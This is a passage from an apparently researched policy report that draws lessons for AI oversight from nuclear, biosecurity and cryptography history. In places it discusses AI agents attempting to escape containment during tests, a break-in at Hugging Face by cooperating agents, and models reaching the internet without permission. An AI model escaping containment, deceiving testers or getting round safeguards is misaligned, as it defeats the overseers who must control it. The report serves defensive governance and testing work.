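| A tenth | 1 in 925 | 73% |
| Half | 1 in 199 | over 99% |

This example uses invented safeguards rather than OpenAI's, and real attempts wouldn't be independent. If the agents are copies that all try the same trick, 1,200 attempts may have little more chance of success than one. OpenAI's agents also exchanged a great many messages, and if agents pass on what they learn, later attempts will be better than early ones.

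A company can limit the number of attempts. A cash machine keeps the card after a few wrong PINs, which is why a four-digit code is good enough. An AI company could likewise stop a test after the first few attempts to leave it, and cut the connections that let agents share what they learn.

The nuclear field has a method for testing defences against opponents who plan, which comes more from security guards than from reactor engineers. Officials define the kind of attacker a site must be able to resist, and a mock attack force then tries to get in. The result is a judgement about that level of threat, not a general failure rate. AI tests could report similar results, for example that a particular agent, given a week and a thousand copies of itself, didn't escape containment. Developers could no longer rely on that result once a more capable agent appeared.

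### Known physics and missing data

A numerical estimate of the risk of losing control of an AI system could look scientific but be little better than a guess. Nuclear engineers know how fast metal melts and how long a pump usually lasts, and they have decades of failure records from similar machines. AI developers have no comparable theory of why a model behaves as it does. They also replace their models every few months, so last year's records cover a system that hardly anyone still uses.

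This objection is largely right about the final number. No one can yet credibly claim that the chance of losing control of a model is one in a million a year. Such an estimate is even less reliable because it depends on the searching agent's skill, which keeps changing.

It is less convincing as a reason to ignore the methods, because much of their value comes from working through the steps. An engineer who mapped the paths to an escape before the July test would have had to ask what would happen if isolation failed and whether anyone would notice. She could have found that the plan depended on a single safeguard even if she didn't know how often that safeguard failed.

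Weapons designers didn't have good failure data for their hardest problem either. They had to show that fewer than one in a million warheads would explode in a fire, but they couldn't burn three million warheads to test this. Instead, they relied on simple physics. For example, they used a part that melts and disables the weapon before the safety devices can fail, and they could trust it because they understood the material.

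The equipment around an AI model, such as a data centre's electricity supply or a lock that needs two keys, obeys known physics, as nuclear material does. A computer with no network cable or radio can't send a model's weights abroad, whatever the model has learned. Nuclear security methods should carry over best to this equipment and worst to predicting what a model will do.

Developers also have an advantage over weapons designers because they can run a model hundreds of thousands of times at modest cost, as in the nuclear benchmark. By the rule of thumb used for Anthropic's classifier, three million tests without a failure would put the failure rate below one in a million, at least for situations like those in the test. That rate may not hold in real use, because a model may encounter situations the testers didn't think of or behave differently when it detects a test.

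Each side would need to learn a lot from the other before any of this worked. After spending a week in the San Francisco Bay Area with a group of national security professionals, Murphy (2026) called for shared knowledge between AI developers and nuclear policymakers in *Two Black Boxes*. The proposal is modest, but it matters because a laboratory engineer who has never watched an AI agent work will probably choose the wrong safeguards to analyse.

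### Proposals for a larger laboratory role

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned document from November 2026, proposed a common hazard scale for AI, modelled on the Energy Department's nuclear categories and the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle germs. The department's national laboratories would help set the levels with the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the defence, intelligence and health agencies. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and each level would have its own safeguards. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies to check that the safeguards were in place.

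The agencies would have six months to publish the scale. That is probably enough for nuclear weapons, where the NNSA already has a working idea of what counts as dangerous. For loss of control, six months is shorter than the several years the Institute for Security and Technology estimates. The agencies could publish provisional levels and revise them, as long as companies didn't treat a low rating as proof of safety.

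The document also calls for testing the levels against real incidents. The Hugging Face case would be a useful test because its rank would depend on the method used. It would rank low by the damage done, since nobody died. But the Energy Department judges a nuclear facility by what could happen without its safeguards, and by that standard hundreds of cooperating agents with hacking skills would rank much higher. That standard seems better for a technology that is improving quickly, because the damage so far is a poor guide to what the next model could do.

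Anthropic's draft bill is closer to the first approach. The government could block a model only if it could foresee, in the near future, more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or badly hurt. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to suspend the model, and Baker Botts notes that no other agency could suspend one. So even if an NNSA laboratory found the danger, the Energy Department couldn't suspend the model on its own.

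The ATOMIC Act would widen the laboratories' work the most. Representatives Celeste Maloy, a Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a Democrat, want the Energy Department to use its national laboratories to test the most advanced models for nuclear-related risks, according to KDXU's *Maloy Introduces Bill Targeting AI-Related Nuclear Risks*. The tests would cover whether a model reveals sensitive nuclear information. They would also cover behaviors closely related to loss of control, such as getting around safeguards, deceiving people or acting unpredictably when the stakes are high.

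Companies that had invested at least $2 billion in AI over five years would have to give the testers secure access, which the NNSA can't demand now. The programme would last seven years, and the department would report to Congress within a year and then annually. The programme is a sensible start because it builds on work the laboratories already do. Its weak point is the spending threshold, since a cheaper model with published weights could be just as dangerous and harder to recall.

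Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have also proposed a mandatory evaluation programme inside the Energy Department. They see its focus on extreme scenarios as a strength, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

Rival bills would give most of the work to other agencies. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced one of them, the American AI Security Act, on 10 November. It would require developers to let the National Security Agency review a model before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The agency would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, and the developer could release the model if the government missed the deadline.

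The FRONTIER Act would have an Under Secretary license outside organisations and require each of the largest developers to hire one, according to Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). After the Hugging Face break-in, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pushed to add rules on containing AI systems to the bill, Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*.

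| Proposal | Who would examine the models | Dangers closest to loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| November 2026 framework | Federal examiners inside companies, using a scale the laboratories helped write | Loss of control itself |
| ATOMIC Act | Energy Department, with its laboratories | Deceptive or unpredictable behaviour |
| American AI Security Act | National Security Agency | Serious cyber threats |
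| FRONTIER Act | Licensed outside organisations | Catastrophic risk, including from internal use |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | A model escaping its developer's control |

The laboratories could help study loss of control without leading the work. CAISI and its British counterpart have more experience with how models behave, and the NNSA has a conflict of interest because its laboratories want to use the same models. A reasonable division would be for CAISI to test the models' behaviour and for the laboratories to try to break the containment, weight protections and shutdown arrangements.

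None of these bills is likely to pass soon. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Democrats are far short of the two-thirds of both chambers needed to override a veto from President Trump, who dislikes anything that might slow the industry. In early December, lawmakers still had no clear consensus on the main ideas, the Associated Press reported. The ATOMIC Act has a sponsor from each party, but bills that haven't passed lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so its supporters would have to reintroduce it.

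## What do precedents from the nuclear field show?

Nuclear agencies worked with private companies and with enemies long before they began testing AI models. In the 1970s, a company in Michigan tried to develop fusion power using ideas close to those behind the hydrogen bomb. After an accident in 1979, American power companies began inspecting each other's reactors, and in 1988, US and Soviet weapons scientists measured each other's nuclear explosions. Each arrangement worked for a while because the parties had a strong reason to cooperate, which AI developers don't always have.

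### KMS Fusion

In laser fusion, a powerful laser hits a tiny shell of fuel. The shell's surface flies outward, which squeezes and heats the fuel until its atoms join and release energy. A hydrogen bomb also compresses fusion fuel, so the US government kept much of the subject secret. According to *From KMS Fusion to HB11 Energy and Xcimer Energy* (Mehlhorn, 2024), Livermore had a classified laser fusion programme by 1963.

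Keith Brueckner, a physicist at the University of California, San Diego, said he reached the idea without knowing about that programme. But he had consulted for Los Alamos in 1953 and knew how the hydrogen bomb worked. In 1968 the Atomic Energy Commission, a forerunner of the Department of Energy, asked him to attend a fusion conference in the Soviet Union, and he came back excited about lasers. The commission wasn't interested at first, according to Scienceline, so he eventually turned to Keeve Siegel, a physics professor turned entrepreneur who ran KMS Industries.

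In October 1969, Brueckner told the government that he thought he had solved the problem. He later described what happened next to Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, in *Interview of Keith Brueckner* (2008). Commission officials told him that his work was classified and that he had to stop. He and Siegel appealed to the commissioners, and the chairman, Glenn Seaborg, let KMS go ahead. Brueckner remembered a delay of only a few months.

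KMS then worked under a "no-fund contract", according to AEC's *Laser Classification Panel* (1971), a set of papers prepared for the commissioners. The government paid nothing, and KMS presumably accepted the government's secrecy rules in return for permission to do the research. The government was applying the "born secret" doctrine to a private company's own calculations, and KMS seemed content with the terms at the time.

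The commission had a conflict of interest because it also owned the company's main competitors. When the commissioners considered relaxing the rules on laser fusion in 1971, their papers included letters from Los Alamos and Livermore on how the change would affect national security. Those laboratories knew more about the question than anyone else, but they had their own fusion programmes.

In 1972 the commission declassified some of the main principles, and that September a group from Livermore published a paper on laser compression in *Nature*. Brueckner had no advance notice. He told Wellerstein he was very upset, because secrecy had kept similar ideas out of his own earlier papers. Even so, he thought the commission had been strict but fair. Wellerstein notes that Brueckner's letters from the time give a different impression, and they are probably the better evidence, since he gave the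 interview more than 30 years later.

On 1 May 1974, KMS produced the first neutrons from laser fusion in the United States, a sign that some of the fuel had fused. It did this entirely with private money, according to *The Participation of KMS Fusion, Inc* (Staats, 1978), a review for Congress by the head of the GAO. Livermore announced a few months later that it had produced neutrons too.

But the company was much further from building a power station than it thought. Brueckner's team had calculated that about a kilojoule of laser energy might ignite the fuel, and he later said this was too low by a factor of a thousand. The national laboratories were too optimistic as well, which shows that secret research isn't necessarily better. Mehlhorn blames this optimism on scarce experimental data and simulations that lacked important physics.

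In January 1975 an advisory panel recommended broader support for laser fusion, including a role for industry, according to *Special Atomic Energy Commission*, a short history by the University of Rochester's laser laboratory. KMS received its first federal contract, worth $350,000, the next month. By February 1978 it had received about $22 million.

The contracts show what a company can lose when a government laboratory has better tools. KMS promised a laser far more powerful than the one it delivered. It had relied on simpler calculations because Livermore was still developing the computer codes that could have predicted the shortfall. KMS later used better codes and found that its laser could reach only about a quarter of the promised power. Dirt on the optical equipment made the problem worse. Livermore's staff then helped KMS modify and clean the laser, and its average power nearly doubled.

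Federal money also changed the company's role. The Department of Energy assigned its own laboratories to prove that laser fusion could work, and wanted KMS mainly to make fuel targets and run smaller experiments. KMS was good at making targets, but it had little else to sell. It closed in 1993 after losing the target contract to competitors.

Some of the work stayed secret even after the company had lost hope of building reactors. Brueckner applied for a patent on his fuel pellets in July 1970 and received it in October 1981. The department declassified more of Livermore's work in the early 1990s, when researchers abroad were already publishing their own, according to Physics Today's *Veil of secrecy is lifted from parts of Livermore's laser fusion program* (1994).

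### Laser enrichment

In June 2001 the Department of Energy classified parts of a laser technology for enriching uranium that Silex Systems, a private Australian company, had developed. Enrichment raises the share of the uranium isotope that reactors and weapons need. Officials worried that a laser enrichment plant might be smaller than other kinds, and so easier to hide.

The case became well known as a rare use of the power to classify private research, but it had precedents. Andrew Weston-Dawkes, who directed the department's classification office, told the Federation of American Scientists that he knew of at least one other case, which also involved separating isotopes with lasers. A former director, Bryan Siebert, remembered that the government had considered some of KMS Fusion's technology classified too. Weston-Dawkes said officials had long contacted private researchers whose work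 might need review.

Silex held the technical knowledge, but the US government could decide who received it and used it in America. The company had good reason to accept the restrictions because it wanted American partners and customers. A 1999 agreement between the United States and Australia also gave the two governments a way to share and protect the technology. Secrecy didn't stop the technology from moving towards commercial use. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed a commercial laser enrichment plant in North Carolina in 2012, although its developers never built it. The arrangement with Silex has no clear end date.

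An AI developer outside the United States might have less reason to cooperate. It can publish a model's weights without an American partner or a licence to build a plant, and the US government would have to rely on the developer's government to enforce any restrictions.

Congress had already seen that the conflict went beyond nuclear technology. In *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), a U.S. House committee considered nuclear secrecy together with secret patents and cryptography.

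### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open and the operators misunderstood what was happening. A similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977, so the industry knew about the fault, but the lesson hadn't reached the operators in Pennsylvania.

A presidential commission said the nuclear industry should set and police its own safety standards. In December 1979, the companies that ran nuclear plants created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to do this.

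INPO sends a team to each plant roughly every two years. The team, which includes engineers borrowed from other power companies, spends about two weeks watching the staff work and asking how they handle problems. INPO then grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5. It gives the grade to the company's chief executive, and executives learn at private meetings how their plants compare. INPO also collects reports of faults and sends the lessons to all its members, so that a fault at one plant is less likely to surprise the staff at another.

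INPO doesn't publish the grades. This makes it easier for employees to admit mistakes, because their words won't appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. It also means people who live near a plant can't find out its grade.

Several things have kept the companies cooperating. After Three Mile Island, executives knew that one bad operator could turn the public against the whole industry. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other*. The industry's mutual insurer also requires INPO membership and considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums. And the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can inspect a plant itself, read INPO's evaluations and order a reactor to shut down.

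At Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, pressure from other companies worked much better once the regulator had stepped in. INPO had criticised the plant for years without getting enough change. In March 1987 the commission shut it down after learning that control room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company a harsh assessment of its management, and the top executives left in 1988.

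American reactors have become far more reliable since INPO began. The average reactor produced less than 60% of its possible output in 1980 and about 90% by the early 2000s. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor to less than one. INPO probably contributed, but nobody can say how much, because the commission also tightened its rules, some weak plants closed, and experienced companies bought reactors from smaller ones.

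INPO can also miss serious problems. Neither INPO nor the commission caught the corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant before 2002, when workers found that acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football into the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the pressure.

INPO still operates. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, nuclear companies around the world created a similar body in 1989. By then, American companies had been inspecting one another for ten years.

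### The Joint Verification Experiment

The United States and the Soviet Union spent decades arguing about how to check each other's nuclear tests. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes how, in early 1963, they disagreed about how many inspections a year a complete test ban should include. Washington wanted about seven, and Moscow offered three. That summer they settled for a treaty that still allowed underground tests.

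In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. But the US Senate didn't approve the treaty for another 16 years, largely because the two countries disagreed about how to measure the size of an explosion.

The Soviet Union preferred seismic instruments, which measure the shaking of the ground from far away. The Reagan administration said this method could be wrong by a factor of two, so a lawful test of 150 kilotons might look like anything from 75 to 300. It preferred to bury a cable near the explosion and measure how fast the shock wave crushed it, which shows how powerful the explosion is. The administration put this method's error at about 30%, which would narrow the range to 105–195 kilotons. Many seismologists thought their own method was more accurate than the administration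 claimed, especially if scientists could calibrate it with explosions of known size.

The two governments agreed to try both methods together. On 17 August 1988 Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada, and on 14 September American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan.

Each side's weapons scientists held secrets that the other side wanted. A cable close to a nuclear device could pick up information about its design as well as the power of the explosion, so the teams used equipment that blocked signals that could reveal the design but still let them measure the explosion. The NNSA and Anthropic solved a similar problem when they built the nuclear classifier.

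Both leaders wanted an agreement, and the exchange was fair, since each country had to open its own test site to visit the other's. The experiment helped the negotiators write new rules for checking tests, and the 1974 treaty took effect in December 1990. The treaty mattered less than they had hoped, because the Soviet Union had carried out its last test that October and the United States stopped testing in 1992. The experiment's more lasting result was that weapons scientists on both sides had met and learned to work together.

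### Securing nuclear material in Russia

When the Soviet Union collapsed in December 1991, those contacts became much more important. The Soviet system had protected nuclear material mainly with armed guards, closed cities and fear of the secret police. It hadn't kept very accurate records of how much material each building held. Now the guards were poorly paid and the borders were open. In December 1994 police in Prague seized about 2.7 kilograms of highly enriched uranium that had probably come from Russia.

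Directors of the American and Russian weapons laboratories visited each other in early 1992. Formal negotiations between the governments moved slowly, so in 1994 the Department of Energy let its laboratories deal directly with their Russian counterparts. They began with only about $2 million and soon had model security systems running at a few Russian sites.

The Russians knew their own buildings, guards and materials, and the Americans supplied money, equipment and methods for keeping accurate records. Some of the first improvements were simple, such as stronger doors and bricked-up windows.

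Cooperation lasted because the Russian laboratories badly needed money and the Americans feared theft. The scientists' respect for each other also helped. They did similar jobs, and a weapons designer was more likely to accept advice from another weapons designer than from a diplomat.

In February 2001 the GAO reported on the larger programme that had grown out of this work. The Department of Energy had identified about 603 tonnes of weapons-usable material at risk of theft, in some 250 buildings at 40 sites. American-funded systems protected 192 tonnes, or 32%, but only 86 tonnes, or 14%, had complete systems. Much of the rest was in weapons buildings that Russia wouldn't let American teams enter.

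These figures measure how much equipment the programme installed, not how much theft it prevented. A new alarm, for example, is of little use if nobody responds to it. Still, the programme protected a large amount of dangerous material, and it covered many more buildings in the following years.

The cooperation broke down after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. The United States suspended many of the laboratories' contacts, and that December Russia said it would end most of the joint security work at its sites. The doors and alarms remained in place, but the Americans could no longer check whether anyone maintained them.

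### The case against the nuclear analogy

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. By late 2026, several experts thought the comparison had gone too far.

Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, accepts part of the comparison between nuclear weapons and AI. An American President can order a nuclear strike alone, and the head of an AI company can decide alone to release a powerful model, so each bears enormous responsibility. But a nuclear strike kills people directly, whereas a released model does harm later, when some of its many users misuse it. Gibbons wants the US government to have more time to deal with the threats from advanced AI.

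A *Foreign Affairs* essay from the same month argues more broadly that the atomic bomb is not a model for governing AI. Governments designed and built nuclear weapons and still control them tightly. Private companies with strong commercial motives are building AI, and they move faster than governments can regulate them. Inspectors can also count and track nuclear material far more easily than the parts of an AI system, and anyone who has a model can copy, transfer and adapt it. The essay is available in Russian as Minval Politika's *Foreign Affairs*, and Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA* retells it in Romanian.

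The essay also argues that nuclear controls have been less successful than people assume. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons within a decade, and today only nine do. But treaties and inspections are only part of the reason. South Korea and Taiwan gave up their programmes under intense American pressure. Sweden and Switzerland dropped theirs because of the cost, and Israeli air strikes destroyed Iraq's and Syria's. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea built weapons despite the controls.

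Luck may also be a large part of why there has been no nuclear war. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a Soviet submarine came close to firing a nuclear torpedo at American ships. Copying the Cold War's crisis arrangements for AI might mean copying a system that nearly failed.

In 1992, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency found that North Korea's account of its plutonium didn't match their measurements. They couldn't stop the country from building a bomb, but they gave other governments an early warning. AI testers can also warn of a risk without being able to ensure that anyone acts on it.

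In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, Horowitz and Kahn (2025) object to the nuclear framework because AI is a general-purpose technology, with uses across the whole economy. They think the framework distracts people from practical rules for particular sectors. By that standard, the NNSA's tests of Claude are sensible, since nuclear specialists judge only the nuclear risk. The objection applies more strongly to proposals for one world body to control AI.

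Nuclear diplomacy is also in poor shape. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026). The 2026 conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without agreement on a final document. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, doubts that the old treaty-based approach will return, but thinks countries may find it easier to cooperate on AI in nuclear systems than on other AI or nuclear questions.

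Most of these criticisms concern treaties and world bodies. They apply less to smaller precedents such as KMS and INPO, because private companies held much of the knowledge in those cases, as they do in AI. But those companies faced an agency that could stop them, and AI developers mostly don't. The Atomic Energy Commission ordered Brueckner to halt his research, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed Peach Bottom. The United States has no comparable AI regulator, although the government has sometimes used other powers, as in its June 2026 order on Anthropic's newest models.

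The ease of copying is a much bigger problem for the Russian precedent. After a uranium theft, a better lock still protects what is left, but it protects almost nothing once someone has published a stolen model. The method works better for AI training chips, because they are physical objects that inspectors can count. But running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it, so counting chips would help most before the model exists.

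### Which lessons survive

| What supported cooperation | Do AI developers have it? |
|---|---|
| A law that made private research secret (KMS, Silex) | For nuclear weapons knowledge, but not for hacking or loss of control |
| A regulator that could shut a plant (INPO) | No |
| An insurer that rewarded good grades (INPO) | Not on a similar scale |
| A physical quantity that both sides could measure (the 1988 tests) | For chips and electricity, but hardly for a model's behaviour |
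| A partner that needed the other's money (Russia) | Rarely, because the companies are richer than the agencies |

KMS offers the most direct lesson for the NNSA. An agency that decides what a company may say shouldn't leave that decision to laboratories that do similar work. The weapons laboratories now develop AI systems for their own use, so a company's testers could also become its competitors. The company should know in advance when the rules will change and be able to appeal to someone outside the laboratories. Appeals would have to be quick, because although Brueckner could tolerate a delay of a few months, an AI developer may have replaced the model by then.

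Agencies should also share useful tools early. Livermore's help nearly doubled the power of the KMS laser, but it came only after the company had promised something it couldn't deliver. The NNSA can't show Anthropic's engineers the answers that worried its testers, but it could give them harmless practice questions on which the model fails in the same way.

Mutual inspection would be useful for AI but harder to arrange than it was for nuclear power. In the 1980s most power companies had local monopolies, so a company in Ohio lost little by telling one in Georgia about a faulty valve. AI developers compete for the same customers. Inspectors from a rival company could start with subjects that reveal few trade secrets, such as emergency drills, staff access to model weights and the isolation of test computers. INPO continued to operate after many electricity markets opened to competition, which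 is some reason to think mutual inspection could work among AI developers.

AI developers have some of the fear that led to INPO's creation, because an accident at one company could bring strict rules for all of them. According to the *Foreign Affairs* essay, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have all reported that models left their test environments and reached the internet without permission, which alarmed officials in Washington. But the essay points out that these incidents haven't yet done large-scale damage, so the fear is weaker than it was after Three Mile Island. Without a regulator, an AI version of INPO might make accurate criticisms that companies feel free to ignore, as happened with the early inspections of Peach Bottom.

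The 1988 tests suggest that rivals should agree on how to measure something before they negotiate a limit on it. Two countries could have their testing institutes each test the same model with their own methods, then compare the results. They could choose an older model whose weights are already public, so that neither side had to reveal anything. The comparison would be less conclusive than measuring an explosion, because a model's score depends on how people question it, but the testers would at least learn where they disagreed.

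*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) recommends starting such technical work now, even if a political agreement seems unlikely, and proposes an exchange of verification experts. History supports starting early, since the limit on underground tests took 16 years to take effect and AI is changing too quickly for another delay like that. *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) argues that governing AI at home is more urgent than building international frameworks. INPO followed that order, but the joint tests show that scientists from rival countries can do useful work before either country has settled its own policy.

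A partnership should also produce something that keeps working after the partnership ends. The Russian sites kept their doors and alarms, and Anthropic can likewise keep running its classifier without the NNSA. But a classifier goes out of date faster than doors and alarms do, so the agency and a developer could agree in advance on who will update it if they stop working together.

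## What do precedents from biosecurity and cryptography show?

The Department of Energy can keep a warhead design secret because few people have seen one. University scientists publish most of what is known about pathogens and cryptography, so officials in those fields have usually had to persuade researchers to withhold some of their work. Persuasion worked best when the restriction was short and someone could use the time to fix the problem.

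### How biology differs from nuclear weapons

Biosecurity, the effort to prevent people from misusing germs and toxins, has no equivalent of Restricted Data. Under a 1985 White House policy, the government should leave basic research open wherever it can and classify whatever it needs to keep secret. Researchers put the genetic sequences of many viruses in free databases, where vaccine developers can use them.

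Biological materials are also much easier to find than nuclear ones. A country needs a large plant to enrich uranium, but germs that cause serious disease live in animals, soil and hospital patients. US law limits who may keep the most dangerous germs, and laboratories that hold them must register. But inspectors can't account for germs by weight as they do for plutonium, because a tiny sample can grow.

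In biosecurity, no single US agency holds the secrets. The United States ended its biological weapons programme in 1969, so it has no current counterparts to the nuclear weapon designers at Los Alamos. Knowledge of the subject is spread across the health, agriculture, defence and homeland security departments and thousands of people at universities.

An AI company therefore depends much less on the government in biology than in nuclear work. It can hire virologists to write test questions and mark the answers, and then publish the scores. This is why Anthropic can publish results from its biology tests but not its nuclear ones, and why researchers outside government could run a randomised trial with novices.

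Officials can still tell a company what its own biologists don't know, such as what terrorists have tried to make and where they failed. They can also provide specialist laboratories, as Los Alamos planned to do for its biology evaluation with OpenAI, and bring competitors together. But officials can't determine whether an answer is dangerous by checking it against a body of secrets, because every fact in it may be public. The danger may come from how well the model selected and explained those facts, and good biologists can easily disagree about that.

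Because so much of the knowledge is already public, scientists and governments have mostly tried to control risky experiments, a few publications, and DNA orders.

### Asilomar and the federal guidelines

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus, which caused tumours in some animals, into a common gut bacterium. Colleagues worried that the bacterium might escape and infect people, and Berg postponed the experiment.

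In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter that asked researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments until someone had assessed the risks. About 140 people, mostly biologists, then met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume, with precautions that increased with the estimated risk. These included sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside them. The scientists kept a few of the most dangerous experiments off limits.

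The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, turned these ideas into guidelines in June 1976. A researcher who broke them could lose federal money. Companies without NIH grants could ignore them, and some feared that sending in their plans would expose trade secrets. In 1980 the NIH added a voluntary procedure for companies, which protected this information. By then it had begun to relax the guidelines because the accidents that people feared hadn't happened.

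The 1974 pause held partly because few laboratories could do the experiments, the request came from leaders of the field, and most of the researchers wanted NIH grants. It also lasted only about seven months, and everyone expected the work to start again.

Asilomar is weaker as a precedent for deliberate misuse, because the organisers left biological weapons off the agenda. The scientists who wrote the rules also wanted to do the experiments. AI developers are in the same position when they write their own safety policies. Some outsiders weren't satisfied with the arrangement, and in 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier work at Harvard and MIT for several months while a group of residents studied it.

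### The H5N1 influenza papers

In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin made versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu in much the same way as people. More than half of the people with confirmed H5N1 infections had died, but the natural virus rarely spread between people. The NIH had funded both teams.

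The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to review the papers before publication. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* publish the general conclusions without the details someone would need to repeat the work. The board could only advise, but the journals delayed the papers. In January 2012 leading flu researchers agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year.

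The journals wanted public health officials and other responsible scientists to receive the missing details. Nobody had a system for deciding who qualified or for sending them the information, and export and public records laws made it hard to build one quickly. In February, experts at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

On 30 March the board reversed its advice, voting unanimously to support publication of Kawaoka's revised paper and 12–6 to support Fouchier's. The members had received new information, some of it secret, and the revised text made clear that Fouchier's virus hadn't killed the ferrets that caught it through the air. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. The Dutch government had made Fouchier apply for an export licence before he sent his revised paper abroad.

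Michael Osterholm, a member of the board, complained that the officials who ran the March meeting had arranged it to favour publication. He may have been right, but however the meeting was run, the board had no way to share the details with selected people, so it had to show them to everyone or to almost nobody.

The review also came late. The teams had finished the work and Fouchier had described his results at a conference before the board saw either paper. In March 2012 the US government introduced a policy for reviewing certain risky projects earlier, while officials could still change the experiments or withdraw funding. AI developers can likewise do more about a dangerous ability before they release a model than after.

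### DNA orders

Many laboratories buy DNA from companies that make it to order. In 2009 several of the largest suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed to check orders and customers. The US government published its own voluntary guidance the next year. The checks restricted access to a material, so a student could still read about a dangerous virus but would have trouble ordering its DNA.

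The consortium has estimated that its members make up about 80% of the market. Screening could stop a smaller share of malicious buyers, because they can look for a company that doesn't screen. Checks also take staff and time, so a careless supplier may be able to charge less. Many careful companies therefore have a commercial reason to want rules that apply to everyone.

To encourage screening, the Biden administration told researchers with federal grants in 2024 to buy only from suppliers that met its screening standard, starting in 2025. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace that standard within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. At the start of 2026 no federal law required every supplier to screen its orders. That year, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill that would direct the Commerce Department to require it. Britain also relied on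 voluntary guidance, while the European Commission had proposed compulsory rules.

After more than 15 years, screening still depended mostly on the suppliers' goodwill and on what grant-holders were willing to buy. The large suppliers did a great deal voluntarily because they knew that filling one dangerous order could ruin their industry.

### Microsoft's study of AI-designed proteins

In October 2023, researchers at Microsoft began to study whether AI tools for designing proteins could weaken this screening. Using only computers, they generated tens of thousands of altered versions of dangerous proteins and ran the matching DNA through four screening programs. Some programs missed many of the designs.

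The researchers treated this like a newly discovered software flaw. They privately told the US government and the organisations that made the screening programs, and worked with them to fix the programs before publishing anything. After the updates, the programs caught on average about 97% of the designs that seemed most likely to work as the original proteins did. Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues published the study in *Science* in October 2025, two years after they began.

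They also built a system of tiered access, which the flu researchers had lacked. Anyone can read the paper, but the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit in Geneva, controls access to the sensitive data and code. Researchers who want them have to identify themselves and explain their purpose, and the checks are stricter for more hazardous material.

The 97% figure has limits. The researchers didn't make the proteins, so they couldn't say how many of the designs would have worked. The repaired programs still missed about 3% of the designs judged most likely to work, and an updated program doesn't help at a supplier that never screens. Even so, the case is a very good model of disclosure, because readers learned that a flaw existed, who repaired it and how much better the programs became, without getting a guide to evading them.

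The NNSA and Anthropic followed a similar process when they built the nuclear classifier, since the agency shared warning signs but not secrets. But they have no equivalent of the Geneva organisation, which couldn't lawfully receive Restricted Data anyway. If the NNSA agreed, Anthropic could still give vetted researchers the unclassified prompts it used to test the classifier, so that they could check whether the prompts resembled real misuse.

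### The National Security Agency and academic cryptographers

Cryptography protects messages with mathematical problems that an eavesdropper can't solve in a reasonable time. Governments did most of the serious research until the 1970s. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford explained how two strangers could agree on a secret key over an open line. The next year three researchers at MIT developed RSA, a practical method that relies on how hard it is to split a very large number into its prime factors.

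The National Security Agency (NSA), which is separate from the NNSA, both broke foreign codes and protected American ones. Good public cryptography threatened its codebreaking. In July 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, warned a professional society for engineers that discussing cryptography research at international meetings could break arms export laws. He said he was writing as a private citizen, and the agency denied asking him to write. Hellman spoke at a conference that October anyway. He presented his students' papers himself because Stanford's lawyers thought the students would be more exposed than he would if prosecuted.

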